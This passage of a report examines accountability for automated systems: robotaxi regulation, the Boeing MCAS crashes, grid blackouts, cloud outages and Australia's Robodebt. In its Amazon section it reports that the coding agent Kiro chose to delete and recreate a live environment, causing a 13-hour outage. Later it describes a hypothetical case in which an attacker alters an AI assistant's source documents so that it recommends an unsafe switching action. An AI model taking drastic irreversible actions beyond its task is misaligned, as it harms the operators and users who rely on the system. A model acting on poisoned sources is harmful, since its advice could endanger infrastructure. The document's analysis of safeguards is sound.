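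| Who handles trouble on a driverless trip | A licensed operator | A technical supervisor | The company's remote staff |
| Possible response to a traffic violation | Fine, or suspension of the authorisation | Restriction or loss of the operating permit | Notice to the company, then possible limits on its permit |
| Position in December 2026 | Largely pending, with full implementation planned for 2027 | In force | In force since July 2026, with some provisions phased in |

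### What Cruise left out

A company can meet all these duties on paper and still hide what its car did. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi developed and operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

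Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and checked before moving.

Cruise also commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the day after the crash. Staff met several regulators and tried to play them the full video. The investigators concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. Cruise's press statements said that the other car had hit the woman but left out the dragging. The investigators blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but found no evidence of a plan to deceive them.

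The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect. It used its powers to act against unreasonable risks to the public and against companies that misrepresent safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November.

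The penalties came more slowly. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

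In Tempe, prosecutors charged the car's supervisor and not the company. The Cruise car had no supervisor, and prosecutors charged the company over its false report but not over the woman's injuries. Britain's law would also have covered the false report and any senior manager who agreed to it. The 14-year maximum sentence would not have applied to this crash, because Cruise withheld the information afterwards. It could have applied if Cruise had kept its cars on the road and another one had dragged someone.

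### Waymo's recalls and the freeway bar

Waymo has been more open with regulators, and its record shows how well the system works when a company mostly cooperates. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall with NHTSA. For Waymo this usually means sending new software to cars that stay in service. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars because those running earlier software could hit gates and chains. By then it had already updated them all.

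A software update does not always solve the problem. In late 2025, Waymo issued an update to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Almost a year later, in November 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

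California acted faster on freeways, but only after the same kind of failure had recurred. On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused its freeway rides. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo resumed freeway service later that year.

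Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

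The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department limited both the company's permit to carry the public and its permit for driverless testing. A department spokesperson called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes him as saying that these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by the May incidents.

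The public learned of the order only on 17 November, when Waymo said it had also paused freeway rides elsewhere. Two days later it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. By the end of November it had removed freeway driving from the service but had no final fix.

The DMV did not have to show that anyone had been hurt, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these freeway incidents. Under the order, the company has to prove that its corrections work. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars continued to drive on ordinary streets. The order is more targeted than the response to Cruise, which lost its driverless permits altogether. Waymo's first fix did not solve the problem, which suggests that a regulator should test a fix before a company resumes service.

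Waymo filed another recall on the same day. A car had followed an officer's hand signals at an intersection, then had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The company had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the notice.

### What a better average does for the injured

Waymo's main defence is its safety record. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. According to Fortune (2026), the 82% figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

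In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rate of the company's cars over their first 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel with that of human drivers. They calculated Waymo's rate from the crashes it must report to NHTSA. They took the human rate from police records in the same areas, adjusted to match the places where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figures because people do not report every minor crash to the police. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's rate was much lower than the human rate for crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

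It is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers on city streets, but Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the human rate relies on estimates of mileage and unreported crashes. That paper left out freeways. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, since the US rate is a little over one road death per 100 million miles, which would mean about three in the distance Waymo had covered. The comparison is also with actual drivers, including drunk ones, while Britain's standard is a careful and competent driver.

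A crash rate can also leave out dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A robotaxi that drives through a closed lane past construction workers adds nothing to the injury count if everyone gets out of the way. California was right to treat the incidents as a serious hazard even though the average crash rate had not changed.

Robotaxis can reduce injuries overall and still injure some people who would have been safe with a human driver. If human drivers would have caused 100 injury crashes over some distance and robotaxis caused 18, that is a strong reason to allow robotaxis, but the 18 crashes are not necessarily a subset of the 100. With a human driver, for example, the woman under the Cruise car would not have been dragged.

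In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the child was probably better off with the Waymo. But the model starts at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school while children were arriving. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Their findings will matter more to the family than the fleet's average safety record, because they can establish whether someone should have designed the car to slow down earlier.

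A better record therefore does not excuse a particular failure that the company could have prevented.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Robotaxi law deals with vehicles that have no driver. The Boeing 737 MAX had two trained pilots at the controls, but nobody had told them about the aircraft's powerful new software. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down,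 and do so again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who decided on training did not know how much more powerful the software had become. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

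On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave a faulty reading. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew, who switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The crew did not fully report what had happened, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. The next morning, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, the missing information, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's response.

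Boeing and the FAA now knew about the danger. They reminded pilots how to switch off the tail motor, and Boeing began work on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most other regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

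The prosecution concerned what Boeing had told the FAA. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, to defer a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors later concluded that it had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a plea deal in December 2024, and the Justice Department then agreed not to prosecute in return for commitments worth about $1.1 billion. The judge criticised the new agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025, because he thought he had no power to refuse. Relatives of the dead appealed.

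US prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, admitted no wrongdoing but paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors.

Tracing, as the Delft standard defines it, failed before either aircraft took off. Boeing's engineers understood what MCAS could do, but the pilots expected to cope with its failure had never heard of it. The repaired software compares readings from two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots, who now train for its failure in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 also requires manufacturers to disclose critical safety systems like MCAS to the FAA.

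### Driverless metros

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s without a new legal category to replace the driver. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983, and Paris converted its busiest line while it was still carrying passengers. Walls, fences and often platform doors keep everyone else off the track, so the software rarely has to identify objects or predict their movements. A central signalling system sets how far each train may travel, and a train that loses contact normally stops. Stopping is usually safe on a closed track, but a car that stops on a freeway may cause a crash.

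One organisation usually runs both the trains and the track, or is responsible for both under its safety approval, so investigators start with a short list of parties when something goes wrong. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the design had no check for this. Because there was no driver to blame, the question was why the companies had missed the fault.

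A separate lane gives a driverless bus only part of this protection, because the bus still has to cross junctions.

### Autonomous ships and the master's duties

For autonomous ships, lawmakers have chosen to keep a master in charge but let the master work from elsewhere. A master has unusually broad authority. Under the main safety convention, the owner may not prevent the master from taking any decision the master thinks necessary for the safety of life at sea.

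The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has developed a code for autonomous cargo ships. It planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Its working group agreed that an autonomous ship must always have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master may work ashore if the technology allows, but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

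Having a master ashore keeps one identifiable person responsible, as British car law does with a company. But the master risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. A master ashore depends on cameras, sensors and a satellite link that other companies supply, and cannot feel the ship roll or smell smoke. Ships usually move slowly, which leaves more time for a decision than in a car, but a master with poor information could easily spend that time on the wrong problem.

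Some of the master's duties are physically hard to carry out from land. A master must go to help people in distress at sea if this would not seriously endanger the ship. A ship with no crew can relay the call, stay nearby and perhaps release a life raft, but it has nobody on board to pull people out of the water.

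## Who is in control of automated power, water and data networks?

People control the automatic equipment in power, water and data networks mainly by choosing its settings in advance. The equipment then makes the fastest decisions without anyone's approval, as it did on power grids long before machine learning. The human decisions that matter in a failure may therefore have been made months or years earlier. Much of the law on driverless vehicles depends on the fact that a car in difficulty can usually stop, but these networks have to keep running because hospitals, homes and other networks need them all the time.

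### Grid control from milliseconds to years

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Grid operators watch frequency and voltage in particular. Frequency is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. It is practically the same across a connected grid and falls when generation is too low. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the fields around its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage.

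Several layers of control work at the same time.

| Time scale | What happens | Where people decide | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protection relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers | Engineers choose the settings beforehand | Mainly research on recognising faults |
| Seconds | Power stations and batteries adjust their output as the frequency changes | Regulators and grid operators set the required response | Mainly research and simulation |
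| Seconds to minutes | A central program adjusts power stations to bring the frequency back to normal | Supervisors watch and can override | Mainly research and simulation |
| Minutes to a day | Software selects which plants run | Supervisors check the schedule and change it when something unusual happens | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |
| Months to years | Operators plan new lines and maintenance | Managers, regulators and ministers | Inspection of equipment, planning studies |

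AI is most common in the slower layers, where someone can check or ignore its output. New York's utilities use it for inspections, outage management and customer service, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Researchers are also testing it closer to live control. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents operate a simulated grid and reroute power around overloaded lines.

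Forecasting software can cause harm even if it doesn't operate any equipment. If it overestimates the afternoon's sunshine and the supervisor relies on the forecast, too few other power stations will be ready to cover the shortfall.

### Why people cannot be in the fastest loop

When a large power station fails, the missing energy comes at first from the heavy rotors spinning in the other power stations. They slow down as they give up energy, and the frequency falls with them. Engineers describe this store of energy with the inertia constant, H, which is the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply the grid's full capacity, S. The stored energy is therefore H × S. It varies with the square of the rotors' speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it, which explains the 2 in the formula for the initial fall:

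rate of fall = (P ÷ S) × f ÷ 2H

P is the lost power and f is the nominal frequency. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with a capacity of 40 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 2 gigawatts (GW). The frequency falls at (2/40) × 50/8, or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responded and the rate stayed the same, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in about 3.2 seconds.

A fall of 1 Hz is serious because relays on European grids begin to disconnect customers at about 49 Hz. The drivers in the takeover experiments needed almost three seconds on average just to take back the wheel. A grid supervisor would also have to work out what had failed and choose which districts to cut off.

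Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and add little inertia unless their developers design them to. If H were 2 seconds instead of 4, the same fall would take 1.6 seconds. Batteries can respond in a fraction of a second, so a grid with little inertia can still be stable, but it depends even more on automatic equipment.

People control systems this fast by setting limits beforehand. Regulators decide how large a loss the grid must withstand, and the operator arranges reserves to cover it. Engineers choose the grid frequency at which relays disconnect customers, and the order in which they do so. A hospital may keep its power in an emergency because someone left its line off the disconnection list years before. Such a system can track human reasons very well, provided the settings suit the emergency that occurs.

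### The silent alarms of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The official account, published in 2004 by the joint US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, begins with FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software stopped working at 2:14 pm. The control room screens still displayed data but gave no new alarms, and the supervisors did not know that the alarm software had failed.

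The server that ran the alarms failed at 2:41 pm, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received an automatic page and restarted the main server, but they did not check with the control room whether the alarms worked again. Between 3:05 and 3:42 pm, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, each time putting more load on the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies telephoned about odd readings, but FirstEnergy's supervisors did not recognise the danger.

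A regional coordinator should have provided an independent check, but its analysis software was out of use for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst forgot to turn the software's automatic runs back on after correcting a problem.

Just before 4:06 pm, a relay disconnected another overloaded line in Ohio. Its settings made it treat the heavy load as a short circuit. The outage then spread through the region in about seven minutes, too fast for anyone to stop by hand. The task force found that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by cutting off 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed.

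FirstEnergy's supervisors therefore had time that a supervisor facing a sudden fall in frequency would not have. But they lacked information and, more importantly, did not know they lacked it. They were on the loop and had the authority to act, but a quiet alarm screen gave them no reason to. A separate check on whether the alarms worked would have helped more than asking them to be vigilant.

The task force blamed FirstEnergy for failing to understand its own system, keep track of its condition and trim its trees. It also criticised the regional coordinators. FirstEnergy had broken several reliability standards, but those standards were voluntary, so nobody could fine it. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards with penalties. Programmers at General Electric, which had developed the alarm software, traced the alarm failure to two processes that had tried to change the same data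 at the same time.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up the official inquiry. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever to result from excessive voltage.

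The problem built up over hours. According to the Government of Spain (2025), the grid operator Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal power stations to help keep the voltage steady that day. One dropped out the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the day. At 12:03 pm an unusual oscillation began on the grid, which investigators linked to abnormal behaviour at a single installation. A second oscillation followed at 12:19 pm.

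Red Eléctrica damped the swings with a procedure it had agreed with its French counterpart, but this left some lines carrying less power, which tends to raise the voltage. Red Eléctrica then ordered another power station in the south to start, which would have taken an hour and a half.

Spain also had large coils, called shunt reactors, that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Supervisors had to connect them manually. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 pm only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. Power Magazine explains that the supervisors did not have enough time to make and process the decisions needed to reconnect the others.

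In Granada, 355 MW of generation disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss pushed the voltage higher and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the system collapsed within seconds.

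Relays automatically cut off customers as the frequency fell, but this could not stop the blackout. Engineers had designed that defence for power shortages. When the voltage is too high, cutting off customers can raise it further.

The three losses totalled about 2 GW in 20 seconds, roughly the loss in the frequency example, but the formula does not explain this blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that the grid had more inertia that day than ENTSO-E recommends, and attributed the collapse to poor voltage control.

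The manually switched reactors support Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's point that more automation can bring more human control. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that Spain had not widely adopted automatic switching for such devices. If a controller had connected the reactors at a voltage chosen by Red Eléctrica's engineers, those engineers would have had more influence over what happened. This might not have prevented the blackout, because several other things were going wrong.

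### Who was to blame for the 2025 blackout

Red Eléctrica blamed the generating companies. It reported that power stations required to regulate voltage had not absorbed enough reactive power, and that other plants had disconnected while the voltage was still within the permitted range. It argued that its own scheduling was sound, given its assumption that "all groups comply with the obligations imposed by the current regulations".

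The rules only weakly supported that assumption. They required a conventional power station to match its target for reactive power only 75% of the time, and set no financial penalty for missing it. They also did not specify how quickly the station had to respond. Red Eléctrica was relying on this service, but according to pv magazine, supervisors could not see in real time how far the generators were falling short.

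The Spanish government's inquiry found fault with both Red Eléctrica and the power plants. Red Eléctrica had scheduled too little voltage control, the plants it scheduled had not delivered it, or both. Some plants had also disconnected improperly. When the government presented these findings, New Energy World's *Voltage missteps triggered the Iberian power outage, says Spanish government* (2025) noted little agreement on who was responsible.

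ENTSO-E's panel also identified the role of those who make the rules. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected to avoid damage. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Power Magazine reports that some generators appeared to be using the manufacturer's default settings. If people control a grid mainly by setting limits beforehand, nobody seems to have done so properly at those plants.

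ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one member from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's regulator, the CNMC, on its 49-member panel, although Austrian and Hungarian experts led the work. The panel declined to assign liability and left that to national authorities.

In April 2026 the CNMC began opening cases against companies for breaking the sector's rules. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the first round included plants belonging to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol. The CNMC (2026) stressed that opening these cases does not in itself mean it blames the companies for the blackout, because the blackout had many causes. Some of the cases concern conduct on other days.

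The first fines will probably be small. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the regulator had calculated these fines, which were for minor infringements. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) puts the maximum fine for such infringements at 600,000 euros. Only three cases involve very serious infringements, and two of those are against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

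This looks like the problem of many hands. Several organisations each made the grid slightly less resilient, and some had apparently done so for a long time without consequences. The fines can establish who broke which rule but not how much of the blackout each breach caused, and they do not apply to the people who wrote weak rules.

### When switching off is not safe

Disconnecting is a sensible fallback for a solar farm because it protects the equipment from high voltage. In Spain, so many plants disconnected that they brought down the grid, and some of them disconnected within the authorised limits. A developer that tests its product in isolation can therefore approve a fallback that is dangerous when hundreds of plants use it at once, much as Waymo's confirmation requests were harmless until a whole fleet sent them.

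Restarting a grid is also slow, because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few that can start without outside help, build small islands of supply around them and then join the islands. According to Power Peak Digest, some of the first attempts failed, but Spain had eight islands running by 3:30 pm. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 12:22 am and Spain's at 4 am, more than 15 hours after the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2026) counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations during the restoration.

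The CNMC has since warned that the full restoration process has never been completely tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A complete test would require blacking out the country, which no operator would do, but an operator can test individual power stations and rehearse the rest of the process in a simulator.

A safer fallback is to keep some of the service going with a simpler controller, such as a fixed pumping schedule or a float switch in a water tank. It will probably cost more to run than a learned controller, but staff can predict what it will do. The operator has to maintain it and its separate sensors, and test the changeover.

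Manual operation is useful where conditions change slowly and enough staff still know how to do it, as in parts of a waterworks. It cannot replace the automatic response to a sudden fall in grid frequency.

Islanding means separating part of a network so that it can run by itself. In July 2021 Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the continental grid for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the grid suffered no major damage, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). Separation did not protect Iberia in 2025, because the fault was on its own side of the border. An island needs enough generation and control of its own to keep running. Hospitals had this on a small scale in 2025 and ran on their own generators, according to press reports collected by Carbon Brief.

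### A water pump in Pennsylvania

In November 2023, attackers with links to Iran took over an industrial controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller regulated water pressure for two townships. An alarm alerted the water authority, whose staff disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. The authority reported no known risk to the drinking water.

Manual operation worked there because the station was small, pressure changed slowly enough for people to manage it, and staff knew how to run the pumps. They also learned of the problem at once, unlike the supervisors in Ohio.

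US agencies found that the attackers probably got into devices of this type over the internet, using the manufacturer's default password. As with some of the Spanish plants, nobody seems to have chosen an important setting specifically for the site. The developer could have required a new password at installation, and the water authority could have kept the controller off the open internet.

### Two cloud outages at Amazon

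Data networks also depend on automatic repair and updating. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing company, had a major outage in Virginia in October 2025 that disrupted apps and websites in many countries. According to Amazon, two copies of a program were updating the list of internet addresses for a database service. One copy was running late and replaced a newer version of the list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the list empty.

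The program could not repair the error, so engineers restored the list by hand in less than three hours. Other services that relied on the database took until the following afternoon to recover. One had built up a backlog it could not clear, and the engineers had no established procedure for that. Amazon switched off the updating program worldwide until it could add protections. The program was conventional software, and its fault resembled the one that had silenced FirstEnergy's alarms 22 years earlier.

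A smaller outage that December did involve an AI agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to delete the system's environment and recreate it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China, and described the cause as "user error, not AI error". An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and in Amazon's view the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a manual command. The company later required a second person to review access to live systems.

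Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault, but the agent's choice also mattered, because it selected a drastic action and nothing stopped it. Amazon also had an interest in how the incident was described, since it developed Kiro and operated the cloud service. DeBardeleben's advice to limit what a system can change and keep its actions reversible applies under either description.

### Matching autonomy to the task

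In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose "bounded autonomy" for infrastructure, in which AI acts alone only within limits that people have set. They argue that learned systems cope with the kinds of variation in their training data but may behave unpredictably in a new kind of crisis. Their table, shortened below, matches four forms of oversight to different tasks.

| Oversight | What the person does | Suggested use |
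|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation; built-in limits and fallbacks keep the system safe | Balancing a grid within milliseconds, preventing cascading failures |
| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Steady operation, predicting maintenance |
| In the loop | Approves each action first | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| In command | Sets the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

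An operator that adopted this table would decide task by task whether a person should approve an action, instead of applying one policy to a whole control room. In Spain that would probably have meant automatic switching for the reactors and human approval for the restoration. The operator could also combine several forms of oversight or move between them as conditions change.

The table does not specify who makes that move, or when. Spain's grid went from a voltage problem to total collapse in under a minute, so a plan that required someone to declare a crisis first would have been too slow. Sharma and Pursiainen also write that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. Nobody can do this within milliseconds, so for tasks that must happen that fast they rely on safe design instead, and it is hard to show that the design is safe.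 Their argument draws on earlier research and technical standards, and they have not tested the scheme on a working network.

*SoK*, a review of security research (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), describes a similar approach called bounded deployment. An AI system gets narrow permissions and limited access to tools, its actions are reversible, and a person approves the important ones. With narrower permissions, the Amazon agent could not have deleted the environment.

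They also give a hypothetical case that shows the limits of human approval. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and maintenance records. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe. A tired supervisor under time pressure approves it, with no independent way to check the advice. An electrical interlock that blocks the dangerous combination of switches would be a better safeguard than a second request for confirmation.

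Google has used a version of bounded autonomy since 2018 to cool some of its data centres. As Google DeepMind described it that year, an AI system reviewed readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose settings for the cooling equipment. It discarded low-confidence actions, and the local control system checked the rest against limits that engineers had set. Staff could return to the conventional controls at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Cooling suits this approach because a building warms up slowly, which leaves time to check the actions and to switch back to conventional controls.

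### What regulators are asking utilities to do

The guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies is the most detailed official advice. It has four principles: understand the technology, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies advise companies to send data out of the control network to an AI system, so that the system does not need permanent access to the network. An attacker who took over the AI system would then find it harder to reach the pumps or breakers.

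A utility that followed the guidance would keep conventional controls available, know which of its products contain AI and be able to investigate what an AI system had done. But the guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for some AI safety components in infrastructure. The guidance also sets no maximum time for returning to manual control or minimum number of staff who can do it, and a small water utility may lack both the money and the specialists to follow it. Because the guidance covers AI, it would not have corrected the conventional settings and missing alarms behind the two blackouts.

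New York's regulators did not know what AI the state's utilities were using. To find out, the Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The News International reports that the utilities must report twice a year, starting within 60 days, and explain whether each system uses conventional machine learning or generative AI. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some uses had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools also bring risks. National Grid, one of the state's largest utilities, said it would provide the required inventory.

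Regular reports would let the commission see when AI moves from answering customers' calls to operating equipment, and ask questions before an accident. But an inventory does not limit what a utility may automate, and it does not prove that a fallback works. It may also be incomplete, because a utility cannot report systems that its managers do not know about. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees use without approval or records, such as a public chatbot that helps a technician diagnose a fault.

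## Who answers when an automated public service wrongs people?

When an automated public service fails, the harm is usually a decision, such as a finding that someone owes money or committed fraud. Even a person who receives a letter about a benefit debt may not realise that the debt is wrong. Because nothing has visibly broken, as it would in a power cut, the failure can continue for years.

The state can also enforce its decisions. A shop that sends a wrong bill normally has to convince a court before it can take the customer's money. A benefits agency may be able to deduct what it says a claimant owes from future payments, intercept a tax refund or make an employer withhold wages. A passenger who distrusts robotaxis can take a bus, but a claimant has no other benefits agency to go to. And when an agency applies one rule to every file, a single mistake in that rule can produce thousands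 of wrong decisions.

Courts and official inquiries have examined three such failures in detail. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS used simple rules written by people. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a learned model, but a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated programme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The amount people could claim depended on their income in each fortnight. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), software took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

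This works for someone with a steady salary. But suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so she appears to have failed to report A$500 in every fortnight of her claim.

If she could not explain the difference, which might require payslips from a job she had left years earlier, the government recorded a debt without staff checking it first. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a royal commission's finding that, in the online phase of the scheme, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone.

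Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of those affected killed themselves. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia judge wrote of many documented deaths connected to the debts.

Claimants and tribunal members found the error early. The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, and it did not publish its first-instance decisions. The government also had legal advice that averaging was unlawful. It did not stop relying on the method until November 2019, the same month it conceded a test case and other claimants filed a class action.

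Judges' views of who was to blame changed as more evidence came out. When the court approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, the judge said ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, which includes a claim for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

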